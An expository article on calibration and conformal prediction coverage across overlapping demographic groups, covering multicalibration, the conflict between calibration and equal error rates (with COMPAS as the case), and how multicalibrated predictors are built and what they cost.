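# Calibration and coverage across overlapping demographic groups, and the problem of partial membership

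## Calibration, coverage and demographic groups: the basic ideas

Statisticians use calibration and coverage to judge predictions with a stated uncertainty. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A method that predicts ranges has 90 percent coverage if 90 percent of its ranges contain the true value. Both measures are averages, so a method can do well over a whole population and still predict poorly for part of it, such as older women or a small ethnic minority. Computer scientists and statisticians have therefore looked for methods whose calibration or coverage holds within many demographic groups at once, even when the groups overlap. Some people belong to such a group only partly, or are only estimated to belong to it.

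### Scores, outcomes and calibration

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that a predictor (a formula or a trained model) assigns to a person as the estimated probability of some event, such as repaying a mortgage or having a heart attack within ten years. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. One person's outcome can almost never show that a score was wrong. If someone with a score of 0.3 has a heart attack, the score may still be right, because three in ten people with that score are expected to have one. Errors can be detected only when many people have the same score.

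| Score | People with this score | Of whom have the outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

In every row the share equals the score, so the score is calibrated, meaning that among people with the score v, the average outcome is v. Real scores never meet this condition exactly, and a score with many decimals may not occur twice, so analysts usually sort scores into bins (everyone between 0.25 and 0.35, for instance) and compare the average score with the average outcome in each bin. Wide bins can make a score look better calibrated than it is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example of a score that looks almost perfectly calibrated with two bins, although it is wrong by 0.5 on average when each score value is checked separately.

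The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with how often it had rained. Higher stated probabilities went with more frequent rain, but loosely enough that he thought the forecaster should adjust his scale. The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters could produce such figures reliably. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, published in 1982, stated the definition in the form of the table above: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. (His main theorem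 is stranger. A forecaster who updates by the laws of probability must be certain that his own forecasts will turn out calibrated, however bad his record so far.)

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Dawid's counterexample is a forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day. Brier's data illustrate how much information this loses. His score adds the squared errors in each day's probabilities of rain and no rain, then averages over days, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have been calibrated and scored 0.42, while the actual forecaster, who was better at distinguishing wet days from dry ones, scored 0.19.

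Poor calibration is often easy to repair. If it rained on only 20 percent of the days for which a forecaster announced a 30 percent chance, a listener can read 20 whenever the forecaster says 30. To correct a machine-learning model in the same way, a developer needs calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The developer sorts these examples into bins by score and replaces each score with the frequency of the outcome in its bin. Training examples would not work, because a model can fit them far better than it fits new examples.

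### Split conformal prediction

A predictor can return a prediction set, which is an interval or a list of possible outcomes, instead of a single number. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes an early experiment in which weather forecasters gave a range for the day's maximum or minimum temperature and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. The forecasters used their judgement to set these ranges, but split conformal prediction can construct them from data, using any predictor. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows.

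1. Divide the labelled data in two. Fit the predictor on one part and keep the other part as calibration data.
2. Choose a measure of misfit between a person and a possible outcome. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. Compute it for each of the n calibration examples, using their true outcomes.
3. Sort these n misfit scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate one is willing to accept. This is the conformity threshold.
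4. For a new person, put into the prediction set every outcome whose misfit is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days its patients will stay. It fits a predictor to old records, keeps 19 patients back, and finds that the predictions for those 19 missed by the following numbers of days:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 5.2

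For 90 percent coverage, α is 0.1, and 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th number, 3.6 days. If the predictor predicts 6 days for the next patient, her prediction set runs from 2.4 to 9.6 days.

The 90 percent figure comes from ranking the new patient's misfit score, which is not yet known, among the 19 existing scores. If she comes from the same population as the other patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in order of size (ignoring ties). The interval contains her true length of stay exactly when her score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18 in 20. If the hospital had used the 17th smallest score instead of the 18th, coverage would have been 85 percent.

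This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would leave their joint distribution unchanged, but it does not require an accurate predictor. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) draws the practical consequence that the misfit scores in the calibration data must be representative of those that come up in use. A hospital that calibrates on surgical patients and then predicts for psychiatric patients has no coverage guarantee.

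A bad predictor produces large misfit scores and therefore wide intervals, and the coverage guarantee does not prevent this. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that one can reach any coverage trivially by listing every possible outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an even less informative rule, which ignores the patient's data and still has 90 percent coverage. It returns every possible outcome with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise.

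The recipe also works for categories. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, define the misfit as 1 minus the probability that a classifier gives to a category. With a threshold of 0.8, a patient's prediction set would list every diagnosis that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2.

An informative set at 90 percent coverage needs at least nine calibration examples. With eight, 0.9 × 9 rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth number, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the set contains everything. The 90 percent is also an average over the calibration data that the hospital might have drawn. Across batches of 19 patients, the true coverage for future patients has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, it typically lies between 88 and 92 percent,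 which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 as a rule of thumb.

### What an average can hide

Split conformal prediction provides marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over the whole population. In the following population of 1,000, marginal coverage holds exactly.

| Group | People | Sets that contain the true outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 800 | 760 | 95% |
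| Small group | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Members of the small group face an error rate of 30 percent, six times that of the large group, even though the guarantee limits the overall error rate to 10 percent. The overall rate is an average weighted by group size, so a small group has little effect on it. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which the sets are always right for 90 percent of people and never right for the other 10 percent, so marginal coverage is still 90 percent. Such gaps usually arise because all groups share a single threshold. When the predictor fits a group badly, more of that group's misfit scores lie above the threshold. More calibration data from the same population will not help, since they only estimate the same threshold more precisely.

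Such gaps occur in practice. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, built prediction sets for the occupations of people in photographs, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Coverage over the whole test set was 89.7 percent, but it differed by 11.4 percentage points between the age groups with the highest and lowest coverage.

Group-conditional coverage is coverage measured separately within each group. A guarantee of it means that every group on the list reaches 90 percent on its own. Equalized coverage is the fairness standard that every protected group should receive the same coverage. If each person belongs to exactly one group, the simple fix is to run the recipe separately in each group, with its own calibration data and threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works.

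Calibration hides differences in the same way. For example, the 100 people with a score of 0.3 in the first table might come from two groups.

| Group | People with score 0.3 | Of whom have the outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Group B | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Both | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The score is calibrated overall, but only because it is too low for group A and too high for group B, and the two errors cancel. If a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 35 percent, it will turn away 60 people whose risk as a group is 40 percent. Dawid's theorem compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain on any selection of days that an observer picks without knowing whether it will rain, such as all days that follow a rainy one. He noted that a forecaster who repairs his overall calibration may still fail on such selections. The table shows the same failure,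 with people in place of days and demographic groups in place of selections.

### Group families and group weights

A score can be calibrated within a group and still treat some of its members unfairly. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a disadvantaged community whose members, on average, are unlikely to repay a loan. A lender could give them all the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. That score is perfectly calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy members cannot get a loan. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observed that earlier work had applied calibration to a few large groups, often with no overlap, which they considered too coarse.

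One might respond by asking for the guarantee to hold for each individual, or at least for each exact combination of characteristics. That goes too far. Calibration for every possible subset of people would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. For coverage there is a theorem: when characteristics vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90 percent at every combination of them, whatever the data looked like, would have to return intervals of infinite expected length. (Angelopoulos and colleagues give the proof.)

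A guarantee can be required to hold for every group in a chosen list or class, called the group family. This falls between a guarantee that holds only on average and one that holds for everyone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' multicalibration, for example, requires calibration within every group in the family at once. The guarantee covers only the groups that someone has chosen to include, so a group outside the family can fare as badly as group A above.

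The groups in any realistic family overlap, because each person has a sex, an age and a race. Consider two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories. If a group may fix any of these characteristics and leave the others open, there are 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 groups, ranging from the whole population to combinations such as Black women over 65. Each person belongs to eight of them. The simple repair for coverage no longer works, since a woman of 70 would have one threshold as a woman, another as a person over 65 and a third as a woman over 65, and there is no rule for choosing between them. Using only the 40 finest combinations would make the groups disjoint, but it brings back the problem of small numbers. A thousand calibration examples come to 25 per combination on average, and the rarer combinations may well have fewer than the nine needed for an informative set. Coverage of 90 percent in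 all 40 would carry over to women as a whole and to older people as a whole, because the coverage of each larger group is an average over its combinations. But people in a combination with fewer than nine examples would get sets that contain every possible outcome.

To handle all these groups in one notation, theorists describe each by a group weight, a function w that gives every person i a number w(i). In ordinary membership the number is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so the woman of 70 has weight 1 for women, for people over 65 and for women over 65, and weight 0 for men. The average outcome in a group is then

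Σ w(i) y(i) / Σ w(i),

where y(i) is person i's outcome and both sums run over the whole population. With weights of 0 and 1 the formula is simply the average over members, and putting a 1 for each prediction set that contains the truth in place of y(i) turns it into the group's coverage. The formula accepts any weight from 0 to 1, and a weight strictly between the two, for someone who fits the group only in part, is what partial membership means.

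## Theory: what equal calibration across overlapping groups demands

Two papers from late 2017, both formally published in 2018, began the study of guarantees for large families of overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which applies to risk scores. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied yes-or-no decisions in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They imagine a population that divides evenly and independently by race (black or white) and by sex, and a classifier that approves every black man and every white woman but nobody else. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, so checking either attribute alone reveals no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen by accident or by design.

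Kearns and colleagues' remedy is subgroup fairness, which requires a classifier's approval rate in every group of a large family to be close to its approval rate in the whole population. (Another version applies to the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier labels positive.) Multicalibration instead compares each group's scores with that group's outcomes. If 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another repay their loans, a multicalibrated score must reflect that difference, whereas subgroup fairness pushes the two approval rates together. Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes such as race and sex, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any recorded characteristic, so a group might consist of renters with two credit cards.

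Calibration can be gerrymandered too. Suppose 1,000 people fall into four cells of 250, with the outcome rates below, and a predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both sexes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated for women, men, younger people, older people and the whole population, but it is wrong by 0.2 in each of the four cells. A clinic that treats people with a predicted risk above 0.6 would treat nobody, although 70 percent of the older women and the younger men will have the outcome. A regression that adds up one effect for sex and one for age, with no term for their combination, produces this score because each effect on its own is zero. The score fails the calibration requirement only once the four cells are added to the group family.

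### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Write p(i) for person i's score, y(i) for the outcome, w(i) for the group weight and N for the size of the population. A score is multiaccurate with tolerance α if, for every group weight w in the family,

| (1/N) Σ w(i) (y(i) − p(i)) | ≤ α.

When α = 0, the average prediction equals the average outcome in every group. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that complexity theorists defined the same condition in 2009 for a different purpose, which was to replace a very complicated function with a simple one that no test from a given family could distinguish from the original. Here the groups are the tests, the scores are the simple function, and people's true probabilities are the complicated one.

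A test that compares only a group's average score with its average outcome can miss large errors in individual scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which everyone has a true probability of one half, and a predictor that gives half of the members a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The predictor passes the test because its average score is right, even though it treats people with the same chance of success as either certain to succeed or certain to fail.

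Multicalibration rules this out by checking each score value separately. For every group weight w in the family,

Σ_v | (1/N) Σ_{i: p(i) = v} w(i) (y(i) − v) | ≤ α,

where the outer sum runs over the score values v and the inner sum over the people who have that score. In the split group, the members with a score of 1 have an outcome rate of 0.5, as do the members with a score of 0. Both scores are off by 0.5, and the absolute values stop the two errors from cancelling. Apart from the way it codes membership, this is the formula in Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. Other authors bound the error at each score value instead of the total.

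A stricter variant, swap multicalibration, picks the worst group separately at each score, then sums the errors across scores. Suppose the score 0.3 is wrong only for women and the score 0.6 only for older people, and each error contributes 0.02. The ordinary multicalibration error is 0.02, because no single group has both errors, but the swap error is 0.04.

### Low-degree multicalibration

Full multicalibration is expensive when there are several possible outcomes, because the data it needs grow exponentially with their number. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, therefore looked for conditions between it and multiaccuracy. They insert one more factor into the first formula, a function u of the score:

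| (1/N) Σ w(i) u(p(i)) (y(i) − p(i)) | ≤ α.

If u is always 1, the condition is multiaccuracy. If u can be 1 inside any narrow interval of scores and 0 outside it, the condition is full multicalibration. Degree-k multicalibration lies between them and uses the powers 1, p, p², …, p^(k−1) for u. Each higher degree adds a constraint, so a score that meets degree 3 also meets degree 2. Full multicalibration implies every degree, provided it holds to a tighter tolerance.

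Even degree 2 is enough to detect the split group. With u(p) = p, members with a score of 0 contribute 0 and those with a score of 1 contribute −0.5 each, so the group average is −0.25 instead of 0.

The general result is that a score that meets degree 2 cannot be overconfident within a group. Let q(i) be person i's true probability, let E be the average over the group, and set α to 0. Multiaccuracy gives E[p] = E[q], and the degree-2 condition gives E[p²] = E[pq]. Then

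E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2E[pq] + E[p²] = E[q²] − E[p²].

A square is never negative, so E[p²] is at most E[q²]. Since E[p] equals E[q], the scores vary no more within the group than the true probabilities do. So if everyone in the group has the same true probability, everyone must get the same score.

Degree-2 multicalibration can miss errors at individual scores. Suppose a quarter of a group has a score of 0.2, half has 0.5 and a quarter has 0.8, while the outcome rates at these scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Each score is off by 0.1, but the errors average to zero both before and after multiplication by the score, so the predictor passes for this group. Degree 3 would detect the problem. Gopalan and colleagues argue that degree 2 already secures much of what people want from multicalibration. This seems right if the worry is that a predictor will show differences between people that don't exist,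 but someone who intends to act on a specific score, such as 0.8, needs full multicalibration.

### Groups that a simple rule can pick out

All these conditions depend on the group family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss the choice of family by imagining an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, finds a set of people who did better than their scores. The learning algorithm may have neglected their potential, or they may have been lucky. Kearns and colleagues similarly point out that, when a classifier makes decisions, one can call any imperfect classifier unfair to the group of people it got wrong, even though nobody could have identified that group beforehand.

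Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose including every sufficiently large group that a simple enough rule can pick out from the recorded data. They call these groups computationally identifiable. A rule might fix the values of four attributes or be a small decision tree. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the rules that fix exactly four define 77,520 groups. A random half of the population does not normally qualify, because it can only be described by listing its members. Allowing more complex rules gives a larger family of groups and a stronger guarantee, up to the extreme of every group that a computer could feasibly recognise. It also makes it harder to search for a group on which the guarantee fails, and this search can be intractable even for simple rules.

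Multicalibration can protect the creditworthy members of a poor community when a lender gives everyone in it the same low score. If a simple rule based on the lender's records can separate them from their neighbours, their scores must be right on average. But if the lender has recorded only that they belong to the community, no rule can identify them, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that the guarantee then means little.

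### Small groups and low base rates

The formulas above divide by the size of the whole population, so they multiply a group's error by its share of that population. If a group with share s has an average bias of b, the left side of the multiaccuracy formula equals s × b. A tolerance of α therefore allows a bias of up to α/s. In the four-cell example, each cell is a quarter of the population and has a bias of 0.2, so the left side equals 0.05. At α = 0.05 the constant score would pass, even with all four cells in the family. At α = 0.01 it would fail, but a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would still have no protection, because its bias could be as high as 1, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1.

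Subgroup fairness, as Kearns and colleagues define it, likewise multiplies each group's gap in approval rates by the group's share. They weight the gaps this way because data contain few members of small groups, and *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) gives the same reason. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records and the outcome has a probability of one half. The observed outcome rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points in a group with 5,000 members and 5 points in a group with 100. Someone who compared the observed errors without weighting them by group size would mostly be responding to noise in the smallest groups.

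But multiplying by the share overcorrects. The small group is 50 times smaller, but its estimate is only about seven times noisier, because noise falls with the square root of the number of people. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) account for this with a measure they developed at Meta. They divide each group's calibration error by the noise expected if the scores were right, then report the largest result. A group's weight therefore grows roughly with the square root of its size, an idea they credit to earlier work by Haghtalab and colleagues.

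Hébert-Johnson and colleagues originally measured the error within each group, so α meant the same for every group. In exchange, their guarantee doesn't apply to groups below a minimum size, and it exempts a fraction α of each group's members. The table gives the largest average bias that each approach permits at a tolerance of 0.01. It ignores the exempt fraction and simplifies the measure of Guy and colleagues to a plain square-root weight.

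| Group's share of population | Error times share | Error times square root of share | Error within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01, if the group meets the minimum size |

In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) object that weighting by group size does not adequately protect minorities, and they list alternatives that ignore size. Differential fairness, for example, limits the ratio between any two groups' chances of a favourable decision, however small the groups are. Max-min fairness measures a predictor by its worst-off group. They concede that both suffer from sparse data. Even if a definition requires equal protection for a group of 30 people, 30 outcomes are too few to verify it to within one percentage point. Weighting by the square root of size seems the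 best option for measuring error, since it discounts small groups only as far as the noise warrants.

Groups with a low base rate, meaning that a small share of their members have the outcome, have a separate problem, whatever their size. *Proportional Multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2022) considers a tolerance of 0.05 within each group. The true rate may then be as low as 0.85 among people with a score of 0.9, an error of about 6 percent of the true rate, and as low as 0.25 among people with a score of 0.3, an error of 20 percent. At a score of 0.3, one group could have a rate of 0.35 and another 0.25, so the first would have the outcome 1.4 times as often. A doctor who noticed this would have reason to trust the score less for one group than for the other.

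Their repair, proportional multicalibration, makes the tolerance a percentage. If r is the score and ȳ is the outcome rate among the members of a group with that score, the condition is

| ȳ − r | ≤ α ȳ.

At any score, two groups' outcome rates can then differ by a factor of at most (1 + α)/(1 − α), or about 1.22 for α = 0.1. This limit helps most where the outcome is uncommon. But when the outcome is very rare, even a tiny absolute error is a large percentage error, so the algorithm that La Cava and colleagues propose skips any combination of group and score range whose outcome rate is below a chosen floor. At high scores, the condition is only slightly stricter than the ordinary one. With α = 0.1, people with a score of 0.9 may have a true rate as low as 0.82, compared with 0.80 under an ordinary tolerance of 0.1.

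### The conflict with equal error rates

Many people would instead judge a risk score by its mistakes. They would want people who will not reoffend to be equally likely to be labelled "high-risk" whatever their group, and people who will reoffend to be equally likely to avoid that label. A score that is calibrated within each group generally cannot meet both conditions.

Suppose a predictor assigns only the scores 0.8 and 0.2 and is calibrated in each of two groups of 100 people. A court treats everyone with a score of 0.8 as high risk.

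| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 (of whom reoffend) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| People with score 0.2 (of whom reoffend) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 32 = 50% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in group B. The predictor makes no error that calibration could detect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the general relation

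FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR),

where b is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. Here PPV is 0.8 in both groups. When PPV is equal and the base rates differ, at least one of the error rates must differ too. Her case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS was approximately calibrated for both, so its unequal error rates were no coincidence.

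Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version that needs no cut-off. They require scores to be calibrated within each of two groups and balanced between them, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, as do people who don't. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

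The reason takes a few lines. Let s₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and s₀ that of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate b, so

b s₁ + (1 − b) s₀ = b, and therefore s₀ = b (1 − s₁ + s₀).

If both groups share the same s₁ and s₀, this equation gives them the same b unless the bracket is zero, which requires perfect prediction (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0). The argument assumes only that the average score matches the base rate in each group, so multiaccuracy is enough to cause the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

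Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. They imagine forecasting rain a year ahead for ten days in two cities, with a probability of 0.8 each day in the first and 0.2 in the second. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts could hardly have been better, since no one could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Yet the first city's mayor complains about lost tourism, because its sunny days had been given a 0.8 chance of rain and the second city's only 0.2. Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalise false positives would help nobody.

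They add that calibration does not conflict with accuracy. They prove that for any existing predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is larger by less than 6α. Large corrections improve the predictions. In the four-cell example, replacing the score of 0.5 with 0.3 and 0.7 lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. Equalizing error rates, by contrast, may require a developer to make one group's scores worse. Giving up calibration also creates a fairness problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different risks in different groups, the person who uses it has an incentive to treat those groups differently.

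This reply is convincing about what unequal error rates can prove, but less so about whom they hurt. Forecasting a high chance of rain does no harm to a day that turns out sunny, but a defendant labelled high-risk may get a longer sentence. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates can lead directly to unequal penalties for people who would not have reoffended. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also grant that someone may want to depart deliberately from the true probabilities, for example where past discrimination has lowered a community's salaries and therefore its ability to repay loans. Base rates will almost never all be equal across a large family of overlapping groups, so unless prediction is close to perfect, requiring multicalibration for such a family means accepting that error rates will differ between some of its groups.

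## Theory: how a multicalibrated predictor is built and what it costs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any family of sufficiently large groups, and their proof gives an algorithm for building one. It looks for a group in which the members who share a score have an average outcome that doesn't match it, corrects the score for those members, and repeats until no such group remains.

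### Correcting one group at a time

In outline, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from the scores of an existing predictor.
2. For each group in the family and each score value v, take the members who have that score and compare v with their average outcome.
3. Where the gap is too large, shift these people's scores by the gap, so that their score equals their average outcome.
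4. Go back to step 2, and stop once every combination of group and score passes the check.

The table shows these steps applied to the four-cell example, where the outcome rate is 0.3 for younger women and older men and 0.7 for older women and younger men. The family contains the four cells, both sexes, both age groups and the whole population.

| Step | People whose score changes | New score | Expected squared error afterwards |
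|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 |
| 1 | Women under 50 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Women who still have 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 3 | People under 50 who still have 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Everyone who still has 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Each correction moves the scores of a quarter of the population by 0.2 and lowers the expected squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The constant score was calibrated for women as a whole, but step 1 breaks this calibration because it moves the younger women to 0.3 and leaves only the older women, whose outcome rate is 0.7, at 0.5. Step 2 restores it. When groups overlap, it is not obvious that such corrections ever end, because a correction for women might miscalibrate the scores of older people, and correcting those might miscalibrate the scores of women again.

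### Why the corrections come to an end

The proof follows a single number for the whole population, the average squared error. Take the n members of some group who have the score v, and let d be their average outcome minus v. Adding d to their scores lowers their total squared error by

Σ (y − v)² − Σ (y − v − d)² = 2d Σ (y − v) − n d² = n d²,

because Σ (y − v) equals n d. If these people make up a share s of the population, the average squared error falls by s d².

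Suppose the algorithm makes a correction only when s × |d| is at least α, which weights errors by population share as the multiaccuracy and multicalibration formulas do. Each correction lowers the average squared error by s d², which is at least (s d)² because s is at most 1, and so is at least α². A constant score of 0.5 starts with an average squared error of 0.25, which cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4α²) corrections. For α = 0.05 the limit is 100, and the four-cell example needs four. A correction may well worsen another group's calibration, but the algorithm cannot return to an earlier predictor because every correction lowers the average squared error.

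This version checks each score value separately, but the multicalibration formula sums a group's errors over all score values. The same limit holds for the sum if the algorithm corrects all of the offending group's score values in one step. The squared error then falls by Σ s_v d_v², which is at least (Σ s_v |d_v|)² because the shares s_v add up to at most 1.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure errors within each group, which makes their limit on the number of corrections much higher. With a tolerance of 0.1, score bins of width 0.1 and groups as small as 5 percent of the population, their algorithm may have to correct a set containing only 0.05 percent of the population. Removing a gap of 0.1 there lowers the average squared error by 0.000005. Since the error can fall by at most 0.25 in total, up to 50,000 corrections of that size are possible. In general, their limit grows as 1/(α⁴γ),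 where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

The finished predictor is a list of corrections. It scores a new person by going through the list in order and applying each correction whose group includes that person and whose score matches their current score. The list's length depends on the tolerance and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of groups in the family or on how complicated the true probabilities are.

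The account so far assumes that the group averages are known, but a developer has to estimate them from data. Earlier corrections, based on the same data, determine who has the score v at a given step, so a gap may be only a quirk of the sample. Drawing fresh data for every step would avoid this but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict the information the algorithm receives about the sample. It submits its current score as a guess and receives only confirmation if the guess is close enough, or a slightly noisy average if it is not. This technique comes from differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record on the answers, and it ensures that the averages remain valid for people outside the sample.

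### Searching for a group is a learning problem

Step 2 takes most of the time. A computer can go through all 77,520 groups defined by fixing four of 20 yes-or-no attributes, but fixing ten of 100 attributes gives almost 18 quadrillion groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to search for a miscalibrated group without checking a list of groups one by one. They label each person who has the score v with their error, the score minus the outcome, and label everyone else 0. If the score is too high for some group, the members' labels are positive on average, so the rule that defines the group correlates with the labels. They look for such a rule with a weak agnostic learner. If some rule in a given class has at least a certain correlation with the labels, this algorithm is guaranteed to return a function with at least a certain smaller correlation. ("Agnostic" means without assuming that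 any rule fits the labels well.) The function does not have to describe a group in the family, because using it to adjust the scores lowers the squared error either way.

Conversely, a fast method for multicalibration would give a fast weak agnostic learner for the same family of groups. To build the learner, one treats any given labels between −1 and 1 as outcomes and trains a multicalibrated predictor on them. If some group in the family correlates with the labels, the sign of the predictor's scores does too, unless a constant function already correlates with them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some families have no fast learner, so the running time of multicalibration for those families must grow as some power of the number of groups. Kearns and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for subgroup fairness.

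Although the problem is hard in the worst case, developers can still use an ordinary learning algorithm and hope that it finds the groups that matter. Boosting does this in many small rounds. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a general form in which the developer fits a regression or a set of decision trees to the current errors, checks on separate validation data which fitted function correlates best with the errors, and moves the scores a small step in the opposite direction. The rounds stop when the largest correlation, adjusted for the size of the function, falls below the tolerance. Ye and Li guarantee multicalibration only for what the chosen learner can detect, so some groups may still be miscalibrated when a decision tree finds nothing.

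Ye and Li also find that too many rounds of correction can make the predictor worse. With exact averages, every correction improves accuracy, but with a finite sample, later corrections increasingly fit noise, so Ye and Li recommend stopping early. In their simulations, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) often had a smaller overall error than a linear regression but a larger bias in groups defined by sex and ethnicity. If a linear regression includes an indicator for a group, that group's errors average zero on the training data, which a random forest doesn't guarantee. When Ye and Li withheld the group indicators, the linear regression's biases also grew.

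Game-based methods treat prediction as a repeated contest between a forecaster and an auditor, with one round per case. The auditor keeps a list of possible complaints, each alleging that a particular group's outcomes are too high or too low at certain scores. It gives more weight to complaints that past cases support. The forecaster looks for a score at which the weighted complaints cancel. If they add up to +2 at a score of 0.3 and −1 at 0.4, the forecaster picks 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3, which balances the complaints on average whatever the outcome. After many rounds no complaint can have much support, because the auditor has kept favoring the best-supported ones and gained almost nothing. Okoroafor traces forecasts of this kind to a calibration algorithm that Foster and Vohra published in 1998.

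This game also works online, where the forecaster must score each case before seeing its outcome and an adversary may choose the outcomes. After T cases, the best algorithms have a total error of about T^(2/3), which comes from balancing rounding error against chance error. If the forecaster rounds to m score values, rounding adds an error of up to about T/m, while chance adds about √(T/m) at each value, or √(mT) in total. The two are equal when m = T^(1/3). For a million cases, that means 100 score values and a total error of around 10,000, or 0.01 per case. In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better by arranging for errors to cancel, but *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proved that this is impossible for multicalibration in general. In its hard case, the forecaster even knows the true probabilities, and there are only three groups, which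 do not overlap. They contain the cases with forecasts well above the truth, well below it and close to it. Forecasts far from the truth cause bias in one of the first two groups, and forecasts close to it accumulate the full chance error. Demographic groups, unlike these, do not depend on the forecast. For a fixed number of demographic groups, the exponent is the same as in ordinary calibration, but a family of groups that grows only as fast as the cube of log T can raise it back to 2/3.

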